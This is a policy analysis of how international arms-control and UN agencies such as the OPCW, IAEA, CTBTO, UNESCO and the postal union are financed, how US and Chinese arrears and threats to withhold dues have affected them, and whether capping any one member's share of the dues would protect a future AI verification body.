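The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW to use the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership. A few UN members, including Egypt and Israel, have not joined the OPCW, so its members' UN percentages add up to only 99.213. OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) keeps the American share at exactly 22 percent and raises nearly every other member's share by about 1 percent to fill the gap. The United States therefore owes €17.6 million and China €16.2 million, out of €80.0 million.

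The IAEA starts from the UN scale too, but it never adopted the lower ceiling, and its largest payer still has a base rate of 25 percent. According to IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), the agency sets aside the largest payer and the 21 members at the minimum rate, then multiplies everyone else's UN rate by

(100 − 25 − 0.021) / (99.965 − 22 − 0.021) = 0.962

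This reduces China's share from 20.0 to 19.2 percent. The three extra points cost the United States about €13 million a year on a budget of about €439 million. They save the other members money but make the agency slightly more dependent on its two largest payers than the UN is.

Actual IAEA bills differ a little from these base rates. The agency has long given 122 members a discount on the cost of inspections, and 32 others cover the difference. It has been phasing out the discount since 2006, and the last group still receiving it now pays 88 percent of its full rate.

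The test ban treaty also sets dues by the UN scale, adjusted for membership (text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The treaty is not yet in force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it, so a preparatory commission runs the organisation, the CTBTO, and bills the states that have signed. India and Saudi Arabia, which together owe 2.3 percent of the UN budget, are among the few that have not. If the CTBTO holds the American share at 22 percent, as the OPCW does, China owes about 20.7 percent. If it instead raises every share in the same proportion to make up for the states that have not signed, the United States owes about 22.6 percent and China about 20.5.

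### Late payment in 2025 and 2026

OPCW dues fall due around the start of the year. By mid-October 2026 the United States had paid about 20 percent of its bill, according to Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of a Washington Post story. That would have left about €14 million unpaid. On 23 November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said that about €20 million was missing, nearly a quarter of the budget, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency. If Washington had paid nothing more by then, its unpaid dues made up about 70 percent of the gap.

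Dallafior told all branches of the secretariat to pause operations from 1 December while she reviewed the plans for 2027. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the pause could include work on destroying banned munitions in Syria. The pause came at a bad time. According to Koblentz (2026) in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Syria's new government had been making progress in clearing up the chemical weapons programme of Bashar al-Assad, who fell in December 2024, and Dallafior had visited Damascus only weeks earlier.

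Some of the delay may have been routine. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* attributes some earlier late payments to the same gap between fiscal years that delays American dues at the UN. But Koblentz describes a halt in American funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, which the gap between fiscal years would not explain.

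The funding limits on the OPCW and a second agency were probably part of the US administration's wider cuts to international organisations, and do not seem to have been punishment for the OPCW's work. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, writes that the State Department had identified both agencies as directly advancing American security and economic interests. An agency can therefore lose a fifth of its income even when its largest payer approves of its work.

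The IAEA has had trouble with both of its largest payers. In November 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that late dues had caused a serious cash shortage, according to *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. In June 2026 he warned that the agency would soon be unable to meet its legal obligations, according to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. He also said, apparently on the same occasion, that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid by then, according to the EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*.

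Grossi had given a similar warning earlier, in World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*, apparently from 2023, where he says he does not know whether he will be able to "open the shop in one month". Late payment at the IAEA therefore seems to predate the present American cuts.

In their Korea Times column, two nuclear policy specialists, one a former chief of staff to two heads of the agency, say that the United States and China have both increasingly failed to pay on time. They call this "bullying behaviour" that could give the two countries undue influence over the agency's priorities. The worry is reasonable, but bullying normally involves a demand, and the column does not identify one.

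Its account of voluntary money is more persuasive. The large Western contributors, consulting through the Geneva Group, held down the regular budgets of UN agencies for decades. The IAEA then had to rely more on voluntary contributions. Donors can direct these to the programmes they consider vital, which lets them shape an agency's work without missing a payment. The United States has long been a major voluntary donor, and China has become a significant one.

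The CTBTO suffered much less disruption. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) lists China among the states that had paid their 2025 dues in full by the end of the year, and the United States among those that had paid in part. The organisation collected about 84 percent of that year's dues, down from about 95 percent in 2024, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Even if the United States caused the entire shortfall, it must have paid at least a quarter of its bill. By 23 August 2026, the United States had paid nothing towards that year's dues, while 95 states had paid in full and 27 in part, including China, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026).

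Savings helped the CTBTO, whose members let it keep $12.4 million of its $26.1 million surplus from 2022–2023, mostly to maintain monitoring stations. The members froze the budget for 2026, but the organisation had added 13 staff in 2025 while American dues were arriving late. The United States is also on the CTBTO's list of states that made voluntary contributions in 2025, so it was supporting parts of the work while falling behind on its dues.

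A member in arrears also keeps most of what it values about the CTBTO. The Washington Times (2007) reported that, during an earlier dispute over unpaid American dues, US officials pointed out that their country would still receive data from the monitoring stations. But the arrears barred Americans from working at the organization.

### The removal of José Bustani

In 2002 the United States used its position as the OPCW's largest payer to try to remove José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat who had led the organisation since 1997 as its first director-general. Members had re-elected him without opposition in 2000, a year before his first term ended, and his second term was due to run until May 2005.

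The American government accused Bustani of mismanaging the organisation's money and staff and of taking initiatives without consulting members. Bustani has always said that the United States opposed him because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and, he believes, made an invasion harder to justify. The two explanations can both be true, since the organisation was in financial trouble and the Bush administration did not want a new inspection process in Iraq that it did not control.

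Washington first asked Brazil to recall Bustani, and Brazil declined. Washington then asked him to resign, and he refused. In March 2002 it asked the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members, to pass a motion of no confidence in him. Seventeen members voted for the motion, five voted against and eighteen abstained. The motion failed because decisions of substance need the votes of two-thirds of all Council members, so each abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

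The United States then called a special session of the full membership, the Conference of the States Parties. A minority of members can win more easily there, because decisions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count. On 22 April 2002 the conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The 48 votes were 87 percent of those cast but came from only about a third of the 145 members. Brazil, China and Russia were among those that voted against.

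The voting rule also made American pressure more effective. In the Conference, the United States only had to persuade governments not to oppose the proposal, whereas in the Council it had needed them to support it. Not opposing is easier for a government that dislikes a proposal but does not want a quarrel.

The United States owed 22 percent of the OPCW's annual budget of about €60 million, or roughly €13 million. Press reports at the time said that Washington had threatened to withhold this if Bustani stayed. The organisation was already short of cash and had cut back its inspections in 2001, so members could see what a further loss would mean. Late American payments had probably contributed to the shortage. Besides paying dues, states that own chemical weapons must reimburse the OPCW for verifying their destruction, and the United States then had the second-largest declared stockpile in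 the world.

The financial crisis threatened the organisation and also became an argument against Bustani. The United States could blame the shortage on poor management, and Bustani could reply that he would have managed better with the money members owed him. Both claims were partly true. A state that pays late always has an advantage in such a dispute, because the damage it causes looks to outsiders like poor administration.

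It is harder to establish how much the threat mattered. The United States was also the convention's most powerful member, and six months after the attacks of 11 September, governments had reasons unrelated to the €13 million to avoid offending it. Some may have feared that it would leave. Without one of the two largest owners of chemical weapons, the convention would have been much less useful to the other members, even if someone else had paid the dues.

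Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. In July 2003 the tribunal rejected this argument and ruled the dismissal unlawful. It found that a general statement of lost confidence was not reason enough to end a fixed term, and that Bustani had not received the procedural protections he was due. It also reasoned that heads of organisations receive fixed terms so that they can act independently, and that allowing members to dismiss them at will would expose them to political pressure.

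The tribunal set the decision aside and awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of the term, plus €50,000 for the injury to his reputation and feelings. He did not return to the post, which Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had taken over a year earlier. The compensation came from the OPCW's budget, which all members fund, so the United States got the removal it wanted and paid only a small fraction of the bill. The ruling may make members more careful about their stated reasons and procedure next time, but it is unlikely to deter a government that mainly wants a director-general removed.

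### UNESCO without American dues

The United States also owed 22 percent of the dues at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, when UNESCO's members considered admitting Palestine in 2011. Two American laws, from 1990 and 1994, required the government to stop funding any UN agency that did so. The members knew this before they voted, and the Obama administration had no power to waive the laws, so the threat should have been entirely believable.

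On 31 October 2011, UNESCO's members admitted Palestine anyway, by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. Admission required two-thirds of the votes cast and received 88 percent, nearly the same share as the vote to remove Bustani nine years earlier. France, China, Russia and India voted in favour. The United States cancelled a $60 million payment due in November.

UNESCO's budget for 2012–2013 was $653 million, so the loss of American dues came to about $144 million over the two years. The director-general, Irina Bokova, froze hiring, cut programmes and opened an emergency fund, which raised about $70 million, including $20 million each from Saudi Arabia and Qatar. That covered about half of the two-year loss, and most of it came from a single round of gifts. UNESCO eventually dealt with most of the gap by reducing its work. For 2014–2015, members approved another budget of $653 million but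 planned to spend only $507 million, a cut of 22 percent.

None of this changed Palestine's membership. UNESCO could hardly have reversed the decision even if it had wanted to, because its constitution provides for expelling a member only when the UN has expelled that state. The laws that made the American threat believable also made it useless for bargaining, because once the vote had taken place, UNESCO could not offer a partial concession in return for part of the money.

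The United States lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference in 2013, after two years of non-payment. In 2017 it gave notice that it would leave, which it did at the end of 2018. China was then the largest payer, and American officials who wanted to return argued that their country's absence was giving China more influence. Congress eventually allowed an exception to its own laws. The United States rejoined in July 2023 and promised to pay about $619 million in arrears, even though UNESCO had kept Palestine as a member.

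The United States' return to UNESCO was brief. In July 2025 the second Trump administration gave notice that the country would withdraw again at the end of December 2026. It objected to what it called UNESCO's divisive social and cultural causes, and it again cited the admission of Palestine in 2011.

This time UNESCO was better prepared. Its director-general, Audrey Azoulay, said that American money now made up 8 percent of the agency's total budget, that voluntary contributions had doubled since 2018, and that she did not plan layoffs. The fall from 22 percent to 8 is smaller than it looks, because the earlier figure was a share of obligatory dues alone, while the 8 percent is a share of all income, including voluntary contributions. UNESCO already received a good deal of voluntary money in 2011, so American dues were probably about 12 or 13 percent of its total income then. On that basis,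 its dependence on American money has fallen by roughly a third.

That reduction is still useful, but voluntary contributions, unlike dues, mostly pay for what the donor prefers rather than what the members decide. UNESCO replaced a payer that could withdraw 22 percent of the agency's dues with a larger group of donors, each of which can withdraw a smaller sum more easily.

### The postal union

The Universal Postal Union, a UN agency founded in 1874, sets the rules for how national postal services deliver one another's mail. Its members choose their own contribution class instead of being assessed on the UN scale. Each class is a number of units, from 50 down to one, with fractions of a unit for the poorest and smallest states. The price of a unit is the union's budget divided by the total number of units, and each member pays for the units it has chosen.

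In round figures, a budget of 36 million Swiss francs divided into 850 units came to 42,000 francs a unit. The United States was in the top class, at 50 units, so it owed about 2.1 million francs, or roughly 6 percent of the budget. At the UN rate of 22 percent it would have owed nearly 8 million. Several other rich countries had also chosen 50 units, so no single country owed the most.

When a member moves to a lower class, each unit costs the other members more. To prevent sudden shifts, the union's rules normally allow a member to drop only one class at a time. The system depends on rich states choosing to pay more than they must, mostly for their reputation, and it works because the sums are small.

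The American complaint was about another set of payments, called terminal dues. When a Chinese seller posts a small packet to Ohio, the Chinese post office keeps the postage and pays the US Postal Service for delivery at a rate set by the union. The union had set lower rates for developing countries, including China. So as online shopping grew, sending a light packet to an American customer could cost less from China than from the next state. The US Postal Service was losing well over $100 million a year on this incoming mail.

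On 17 October 2018 the United States gave the one year's notice required to leave the Universal Postal Union. It said it would set its own delivery rates either way, and would stay if the union let it do so as a member.

US dues were a very small part of the pressure on the Universal Postal Union. They made up 6 percent of its income, and losing them would have been an inconvenience. A US withdrawal would also have left every other postal service without agreed terms for sending mail to one of the world's largest markets. Those services could have negotiated separate agreements, but probably not all of them in time for the 2019 Christmas season. The United States would have suffered too, since its exporters and its voters abroad use the same system, and this may be why it kept negotiating until the last month.

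The union called an extraordinary congress in Geneva for September 2019, only the third in its history. Members rejected a proposal to let every country set its own rates immediately, then agreed on a compromise without opposition. Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letters and small packets a year could set their own rates from July 2020, within limits tied to their domestic prices. The others could follow in stages between 2021 and 2025. The United States withdrew its notice a few days before it would have taken effect.

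The agreement also required a country that used the early option to pay the union 8 million francs a year for five years, nearly four times the annual American dues. The United States got the change it wanted but agreed to pay the union more, whereas its 2000 deal at the UN lowered its share of the dues. The new delivery rates were worth far more to it than either the extra payments or its dues.

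Many other members had wanted a similar change. Postal services in Canada, Brazil and the Nordic countries were also losing money on cheap packets from Asia, and the union had already begun raising the rates gradually. The American notice mainly forced members to agree within a year, when they might otherwise have argued for a decade. China lost part of its discount but kept its access to the American market and had time to adapt.

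### What the size of the share explains

A payer with a 22 percent share succeeded at the OPCW but failed at UNESCO, and one with a 6 percent share succeeded at the postal union. The size of the share therefore did not decide the outcome, though it did determine how much damage a stoppage could do. UNESCO planned to spend 22 percent less once it had used up its first remedies, and the OPCW was preparing to stop operations in 2026 with about a quarter of its money missing. No payer could have caused a shortfall that large at the postal union.

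Reserves affect how soon unpaid dues harm an agency. The CTBTO had a surplus to draw on and still expanded its staff, even though it lost a larger proportion of its dues in 2025 than in 2024. The IAEA came within weeks of running out of money. Its secretariat has proposed increasing its reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. The EU supports the increase, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*. American dues at the base rate are about €110 million, so the larger reserve would cover a late payment but not a refusal to pay.

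Speed mattered in both American successes. Bustani was dismissed only a month after the failed vote in the OPCW's Council, so his supporters had little time to organise, let alone find €13 million. The postal union had a fixed date after which the mail might stop. UNESCO's members, by contrast, faced their worst year immediately after the vote, and every later year was easier because they had already made the cuts. A stoppage loses much of its force once it has happened, because the payer has nothing left to withdraw except its membership. The United States had not paid UNESCO for seven years when it left in 2018.

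Other governments' views of the demand seem to explain more than any of this. At UNESCO, 107 governments had publicly taken the opposite side on a question they cared about, and retreating because of an American law would have humiliated them. At the postal union, a substantial group shared the American complaint. In the Bustani case, most governments did not want him removed but did not think keeping him was worth a fight, and only seven voted to keep him.

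The demands also differed in how easily members could meet them. Members could replace a director-general in one vote while losing little directly themselves. They could phase in postal rates over several years and offer each group something. But they had to either admit Palestine or refuse, and after they admitted it in October 2011, no outcome remained that the United States could accept.

A country that pays a small share of an agency's budget can still have leverage if other members need it for something besides money. The United States had leverage in the postal union because other countries wanted to send it mail. A verification body such as the OPCW also needs its large members for more than their dues, because it has to inspect them. If the United States or China left, inspectors would lose access to one of the world's largest chemical industries, and other members might reasonably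 ask why they should stay open to inspection. Lowering either country's dues would not reduce that risk.

These are only three cases, all involving the same country, and they differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. All three also became public, whereas a threat that works early may leave no vote or arrears to study. After the UNESCO decision, Palestinian leaders put off plans to apply to other UN agencies, probably in part for fear of further American cuts. When Palestine joined the OPCW in 2018, the United States kept funding the OPCW, most likely because it is not a UN agency and the two laws did not clearly apply.

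## How much does a cap reduce the damage one or two payers can do?

A 22 percent ceiling gives an organisation little protection against losing its largest payer, and almost none against losing its two largest. A cap of about 10 percent would protect it much better, but would raise every other member's dues by more than a third. We can see why by calculating who makes up the difference when a cap lowers a large share, and how long an organisation can keep running without the missing money.

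### Where the capped points go

Suppose a cap lowers one state's share from *u* to *k*. The budget stays the same, so the other members, who used to pay 1 − *u* of it, must now pay 1 − *k*. If they split the extra cost in proportion to their existing shares, then for each of them

new share = old share × (1 − *k*)/(1 − *u*)

The formula ignores the minimum rate and the special limit for the least developed countries, which involve too little money to matter here.

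If the American share falls from 25 to 22 percent, every other member's share is multiplied by 0.78/0.75, or 1.04. China, which owes 20.004 percent today, would owe 19.23 percent under a 25 percent ceiling. The lower ceiling therefore adds almost 0.8 of a point to China's share, and the two countries' combined share falls by only 2.2 points, from 44.2 to 42.0 percent. China pays 25.6 percent of what members other than the United States pay, so it takes on 25.6 percent of any cut in the American share.

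Under the UN's full method, China would pay about 19.5 percent of dues if the ceiling were 25 percent. Lowering the ceiling to 22 percent cuts the two largest payers' combined share by about 2.5 points, less than the three-point cut in the ceiling.

When a cap applies to several states, the multiplier for everyone else is one minus the capped states' new combined share, divided by one minus their old combined share. With a 10 percent cap on all members, the United States and China would together owe 20 percent instead of 42, and the multiplier would be 0.80/0.58, or 1.38. On the current United Nations scale, Japan's share would rise from 6.9 to 9.6 percent, an increase of about $84 million a year. Germany's would rise from 5.7 to 7.9 percent, and India's from 1.1 to 1.5 percent. India would owe an extra $13 million a year, though its income per person is far below the average.

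In all, 22 percentage points of the regular budget, about $700 million a year, would shift from some members to others. The 2000 deal shifted three points, and that took a year of intense lobbying and a private gift.

A 10 percent cap would make it harder for a few states to do great damage. Today two states owe 42 percent of the budget. Under the cap, it would take five states to reach that share, with the United States, China, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom together owing 43 percent.

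However, four of those five are allies, and a cap on each state's share does not limit what several states can withhold together. The Group of Seven (the United States and six other large, rich democracies) owes 47.8 percent of the regular budget today and would still owe 45.6 percent. The European Union's members owe 22.3 percent, according to GZERO Media, and would owe about 31 percent. China's share would halve, saving it over $300 million a year, but it might still object to a rule that cut its own share so sharply and left the combined share of the United States and its allies almost unchanged.

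### How long can an organisation last?

The harm from a stoppage depends on how much money is missing, and also on what the organisation can cut and what it has saved. Let *w* be the share of the budget that members withhold. Let *A* be the part of the budget that a verification body can cut without stopping inspections, and *R* its reserve, as a fraction of a year's budget. After making its cuts, the body is short by *w* − *A* each year, so over *T* years it needs *T* × (*w* − *A*) from the reserve. It lasts *T* years if

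*w* ≤ *A* + *R*/*T*

Suppose a body can cut 5 percent of its budget and has a reserve worth two months of spending, or 16.7 percent of its annual budget. It can survive for one year if members withhold no more than 21.7 percent of the budget, and for two years if they withhold no more than 13.3 percent each year.

A payer with a 22 percent share is therefore just large enough to exhaust the reserve within a year if it stops paying. The reserve would last 11.8 months, compared with 10 months if the payer owed 25 percent, so a cut from 25 to 22 percent, like the one in 2000, would give this body less than two extra months. If both of the largest payers stopped paying, the same cut would add about nine days.

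If both payers stop, the body needs a cap at half those limits to survive, which is 10.8 percent for one year or 6.7 percent for two. The table applies several caps to the current UN scale. The last two columns assume that the other members' money arrives evenly through the year.

| Cap, in percent | Two largest together | Change in dues of members below the cap | Japan's share | Money lasts if one stops | Money lasts if both stop |
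|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44.2 | −4 percent | 6.7 | 10 months | 5.1 months |
| 22 (today) | 42.0 | none | 6.9 | 11.8 months | 5.4 months |
| 15 | 30.0 | +21 percent | 8.4 | 20 months | 8 months |
| 10.8 | 21.7 | +35 percent | 9.4 | 34 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 20.0 | +38 percent | 9.6 | 40 months | 13 months |
| 6.7 | 13.3 | +62 percent | 6.7 | 10 years | 24 months |

The 6.7 percent cap would also apply to Japan and Germany, so Japan would pay slightly less than it does now, while India's dues would rise by 62 percent. A lower cap shifts more of the cost to middle-sized and poorer members because more of the rich ones reach it.

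Prompt payment by the other members helps a good deal within a single year. If both large payers stopped paying and all other members paid in full in January, the money would last until mid-October instead of mid-June.

The OPCW's recent financial trouble offers a rough check on the test. In 2024 its reserve was full at €8.1 million and could cover less than two months of operations, according to OPCW's *Statement at the 56th Session of the Advisory Body* (2024). The reserve was equal to about a tenth of the OPCW's 2026 dues. Suppose it was still full at the start of 2026, a quarter of the dues never came, the rest came in January, and the OPCW cut its spending by 5 percent. The OPCW would then have run out of money in late November. Its director-general announced a pause from 1 December. The match is partly luck, since members do not all pay in January, but it suggests that the test's estimates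 are about the right size.

### Are 5 percent and two months realistic?

The two-month reserve in the example is generous by the standards of existing verification bodies. The IAEA's proposed reserve is only one month's budget, and the EEAS expects talks on the details in 2027. With a one-month reserve, the limit for surviving one year falls from 21.7 to 13.3 percent, and the cap that would protect against both payers stopping falls from 10.8 to 6.7 percent. Unpaid dues at the IAEA had reached €124.2 million, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, more than three times the proposed reserve.

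Cutting 5 percent without affecting inspections may also be hard. Staff costs make up 74 percent of the IAEA's operational regular budget, according to the G77 (2026). Most of the rest presumably goes to travel, equipment and laboratory work, all of which inspectors need.

Cutting posts also saves money slowly. In December 2025 the UN's controller said that more than 1,000 staff had left, and that the organisation had to make sure they still received their salaries and entitlements during the transition, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). A nominal 5 percent cut may therefore save much less than that in its first year.

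The OPCW's draft budget for 2026 kept spending flat in cash terms and cut the number of planned chemical industry inspections under Article VI of the convention from the usual 241 to 210. India's delegation objected in *Administrative and Financial Matters* that the organisation could afford all 241 within the same budget. If India was right, the OPCW could have saved elsewhere but chose not to. Either way, a body that responds to a budget freeze by planning 13 percent fewer inspections has an *A* close to zero in practice.

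The test also assumes that a body can keep its unspent money, which the UN's old rule did not allow.

### A larger reserve instead of a lower cap

A larger reserve can give the same protection as a lower cap, usually for less money. With today's shares, a body that can cut its budget by 5 percent would need a reserve of 37 percent of its annual budget, or about four and a half months, to get through a year in which neither payer paid. That is 20 percentage points more than the reserve in the example. A cap of 10.8 percent would give the same protection by shifting 20 points of the budget to the other members.

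Members would pay for the reserve once, but for the cap every year. If they paid for the reserve according to the normal scale, the United States and China would also provide 42 percent of it. To survive two years, the body would need a reserve of 74 percent of its budget, and the extra money would equal what a 6.7 percent cap would shift in two years. In general, a reserve that protects the body for *T* years costs as much as *T* years of a cap that gives the same protection, and members pay nothing more until the body draws on it.

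A reserve may already be spent when a large payer stops, because organisations use it to cover ordinary late payment. The UN has drawn on its reserves five times since July 2019 and borrowed a record $607 million from them in 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. That was nearly a fifth of the year's dues. If a payer stops in a year when the reserve is already covering someone else's delay, *R* is close to zero and the organisation can survive only a loss that it can match with spending cuts. A lower cap reduces the damage even when the reserve is empty. Governments may also find it easier to pay late if they know a reserve will cover the gap.

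### If one payer stops

If the United States pays nothing and every other member pays in full, the organisation receives 78 percent of its dues. On the assumptions above, it has nearly a year to find a solution, which is long enough for most organisations to adopt a new budget.

If the United States stops paying, China immediately becomes the source of about 25.6 percent of the cash received, more than the United States' official share. This is true whether the other members leave the gap unfilled or all cover it in proportion to their dues. The ceiling does not prevent this, as at the WHO. With a 10 percent cap, China would supply about 11 percent after an American stoppage.

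Smaller payers also gain leverage once a larger one has stopped paying. Japan, which pays 6.9 percent of dues, could not seriously threaten a healthy organisation with a two-month reserve, because the shortfall after cuts would be less than 2 percent a year. But if the United States had already stopped paying and Japan then did the same, the money would last 8.4 months instead of 11.8.

### If both stop for separate reasons

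Losing both payers leaves 58 percent of the dues and, in the example, enough money for 5.4 months. How likely this is depends on how often each country stops paying and whether one stoppage makes the other more likely. If, for illustration, each stops paying in one year out of ten and the two decisions are independent, both would stop in one year out of a hundred. The chance of at least one such year over 30 years is 26 percent, which is high for an organisation that would run out of money by midsummer.

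The two decisions may not be independent, though, because tight budgets and domestic politics can affect several governments at once. In 2025 a third of the governments on the aid committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, announced large aid cuts at the same time. OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system* calls this unprecedented in recent decades. These governments include the committee's four largest donors (the United States, Germany, France and the United Kingdom), which provided about half of committee members' contributions to development agencies in 2024. This money is mostly voluntary, so it is easier to cut than dues, but the same pressures apply to both.

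The United States and China are less alike than those four donors. A more plausible link between them is that when one government refuses to pay, the other has less reason to. China may not want to keep an organisation running for the benefit of a rival that pays nothing, or it may expect something in return because its own money has become more valuable.

If China and the United States stay away for separate reasons, the organisation can try to bring one of them back. Regaining China's dues would make the money last about twelve months instead of about five, and regaining the American dues instead would make it last thirteen. But a concession to one may keep its rival away.

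### If both stop together

The result of the survival test is the same for a joint stoppage, since the same amount of money is missing. But the bargaining changes if the two governments make a single demand, because it is much harder to win back one of them separately, and each can assure the other that it will hold out.

Donors who react to the same event can have much the same effect as donors who agree to act together. In January 2024 the United States and other major donors suspended funding for UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, after reports that some of its employees might have taken part in the Hamas attack on Israel. The suspensions put $440 million at risk, about a third of the agency's annual budget, according to the Forced Migration Review. Most donors later resumed payment, but the United States, the largest, decided to withhold funding until at least March 2025.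 A cap on each donor's share would have helped only partly, because the donors all suspended funding for the same reason.

A cap could still give the other members more time to agree on a new budget and new dues, because the money would run out after thirteen months instead of five. But it would not lower what they finally have to pay. To keep the full budget without the United States and China, the other members would have to pay 72 percent more than they do now. If a 10 percent cap were already in place, it would have raised their dues by 38 percent, and they would then have to pay another 25 percent on top of that, which compounds to the same 72 percent.

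The cap therefore works like insurance. Other members pay 38 percent more every year, even when nothing goes wrong, so that they face a smaller sudden increase if the largest payers stop paying. The value of the cap depends mostly on whether those members could agree to a 72 percent increase in a crisis. They might for a body with a small budget, such as the OPCW, where the United States and China together owe about €34 million of the €80 million in dues.

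### If one stops and the other fills the gap

The organisation's finances look healthy in only one of the four situations, when China replaces all the missing American money. The organisation would then need neither cuts nor its reserve, but China would supply 42 percent of its income, and it would last only about five months if China changed its mind. With a 10 percent cap, China would supply 20 percent after taking over the American share, about the same share as it owes the UN today.

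A ceiling alone cannot prevent this kind of dependence, because it applies only to dues. States and other donors can give as much voluntary money as they like unless the organisation also limits gifts. The OECD says that the Gates Foundation has become the largest contributor to the WHO's core budget, and that the American withdrawal will probably raise the foundation's share further.

UNESCO is the closest real example. China was its leading donor from 2018 to 2023, while the United States was outside the organisation. Shortly after the United States announced its departure, UNESCO appointed a Chinese official as deputy director-general, its second most senior post. The OECD presents this as an example of how money can increase influence. The timing fits, but the evidence is weak because a large contributor might have obtained a senior post anyway.

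Other donors besides China also helped fill the gap. Between 2011 and 2019, the rich countries on the OECD's aid committee raised their earmarked contributions to UNESCO from $47.2 million to $123.5 million a year, while their core contributions fell by 9 percent. The increase was roughly comparable to the lost American dues, but it took eight years to build up, and UNESCO could spend the money only on purposes the donors chose.

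UNESCO kept running on a smaller income. MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations, found in 2020 that UNESCO's members had not narrowed its work enough to match that income. Managers protected the programmes and cut administration instead. In a second assessment in 2025, MOPAN found that UNESCO still did useful work, but that years of underfunding had slowed the development of its management systems. An underfunded inspection body could probably similarly keep visiting sites for years while its laboratories and data systems fell behind.

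Replacing dues with voluntary money can also change how an organisation employs its staff. Ege and Bauer (2017), in *How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations*, studied the finances and staffing of 15 UN agencies. Voluntary money allowed the agencies to hire more people, but when an agency came to depend more on it, the proportion of permanent staff fell in the following years. An inspector on a short contract has more reason to worry about offending the government whose money pays for the next one. However, Ege and Bauer did not measure staff decisions, so their results do not show that temporary staff give in to donors.

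### A smaller share also means a smaller stake

The survival test treats a payer's behaviour as fixed, but a cap may change it. The United States, with its 22 percent share, pays $22 of every extra $100 the UN spends. If its share were 10 percent, it would pay $10 and have less reason to object to waste. Schaefer has complained to GZERO Media that countries with little "financial skin in the game" often vote on budgets that others must pay for. A low cap would move the two largest payers slightly closer to that position.

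A cap probably reduces the damage only modestly. Under a 10 percent cap, the United States and China would still owe more than anyone else, and Japan and Germany would have more reason to watch spending than they do now. Perhaps half a dozen governments would scrutinize the budget, instead of two. That may be an improvement if the two largest payers have been using budget reviews to weaken work they dislike, but governments with only a moderate interest in the budget may also leave the hard questions to one another.

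A smaller share could also make it easier for a government to stop paying, because withholding would do less visible damage and so draw less blame. But the government would also save less money and have less leverage. The American record does not show which effect is stronger.

### New payers can default too

A cap helps only if the members that take on the extra dues pay them. Under a 10 percent cap, the 191 UN members other than the two largest payers would owe 80 percent of the budget. The body in the example could survive a year without the two largest payers' dues only if no more than 2.1 percent of the other members' dues went unpaid. At the end of 2025, 42 of the UN's 193 members had not paid in full, though many of them owe little.

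If only one large payer stopped, the margin would be much wider, about 13 percent of everyone else's dues. A 10 percent cap is therefore a solid defence against one stoppage, but it could easily fail if two large payers stopped.

Most of the extra money would come from rich countries with good payment records. According to Asia-Pacific specialists in The Korea Times, Japan, South Korea and Australia pay the IAEA in full and on time, and the United States and China exploit this. A 10 percent cap would require the three reliable payers to pay 38 percent more. Their governments could probably afford it, but they may be less willing to explain to their parliaments why the world's two largest economies should get a discount because they are unreliable.

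A more serious risk is that a sudden increase could push some countries with weak finances into arrears, and a few might lose their votes. Members could avoid this by exempting poorer states from the extra dues, but then Japan's share would reach the 10 percent cap and the remaining rich countries would face even larger increases.

### Does less damage mean less influence?

A cap that halves the damage when a payer stops paying does not necessarily halve that payer's influence, as the American disputes with the postal union and UNESCO suggest. Governments can also put pressure on an organisation through voluntary contributions, senior appointments or their control over what inspectors may visit, and a cap on dues does not limit any of these.

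Lall (2017), in *Beyond Institutional Design*, gives a more general reason to doubt that a funding rule can secure independence. He collected data on 53 international organisations, using performance ratings from five official government evaluations and a survey of the organisations' staff. He argues that organisations perform badly mainly because states use them for narrow national purposes, and that those with real freedom from states perform better. In his view, formal rules cannot guarantee that freedom, which comes from alliances with certain outside partners above and below the level of the state, and from work so technical that governments find it hard to direct.

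Lall compares two UN food agencies with similar memberships, mandates, governing bodies and staff numbers. The World Food Programme had the eighth-highest average rating among the fifty organisations he charts, and the Food and Agriculture Organization had the fifth-lowest. In the OECD analysis, the World Food Programme is also among the agencies most dependent on a few donors and on voluntary money, so concentrated funding evidently does not prevent an organisation from doing its job well.

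The comparison is less reassuring for a verification body. The ratings come from donor governments, which may prefer agencies that do what donors want. The World Food Programme's main donors want it to deliver food, so their interests usually match its purpose. An inspection body may have to report that one of its largest payers has broken the rules, which puts the payer's interest in direct conflict with the body's purpose. As Lall's argument suggests, technical work may give inspectors some protection because a government cannot easily dictate the result of a laboratory test, but it can still refuse to pay for the laboratory.

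## Who would pay for an AI verification body, and would a ceiling protect it?

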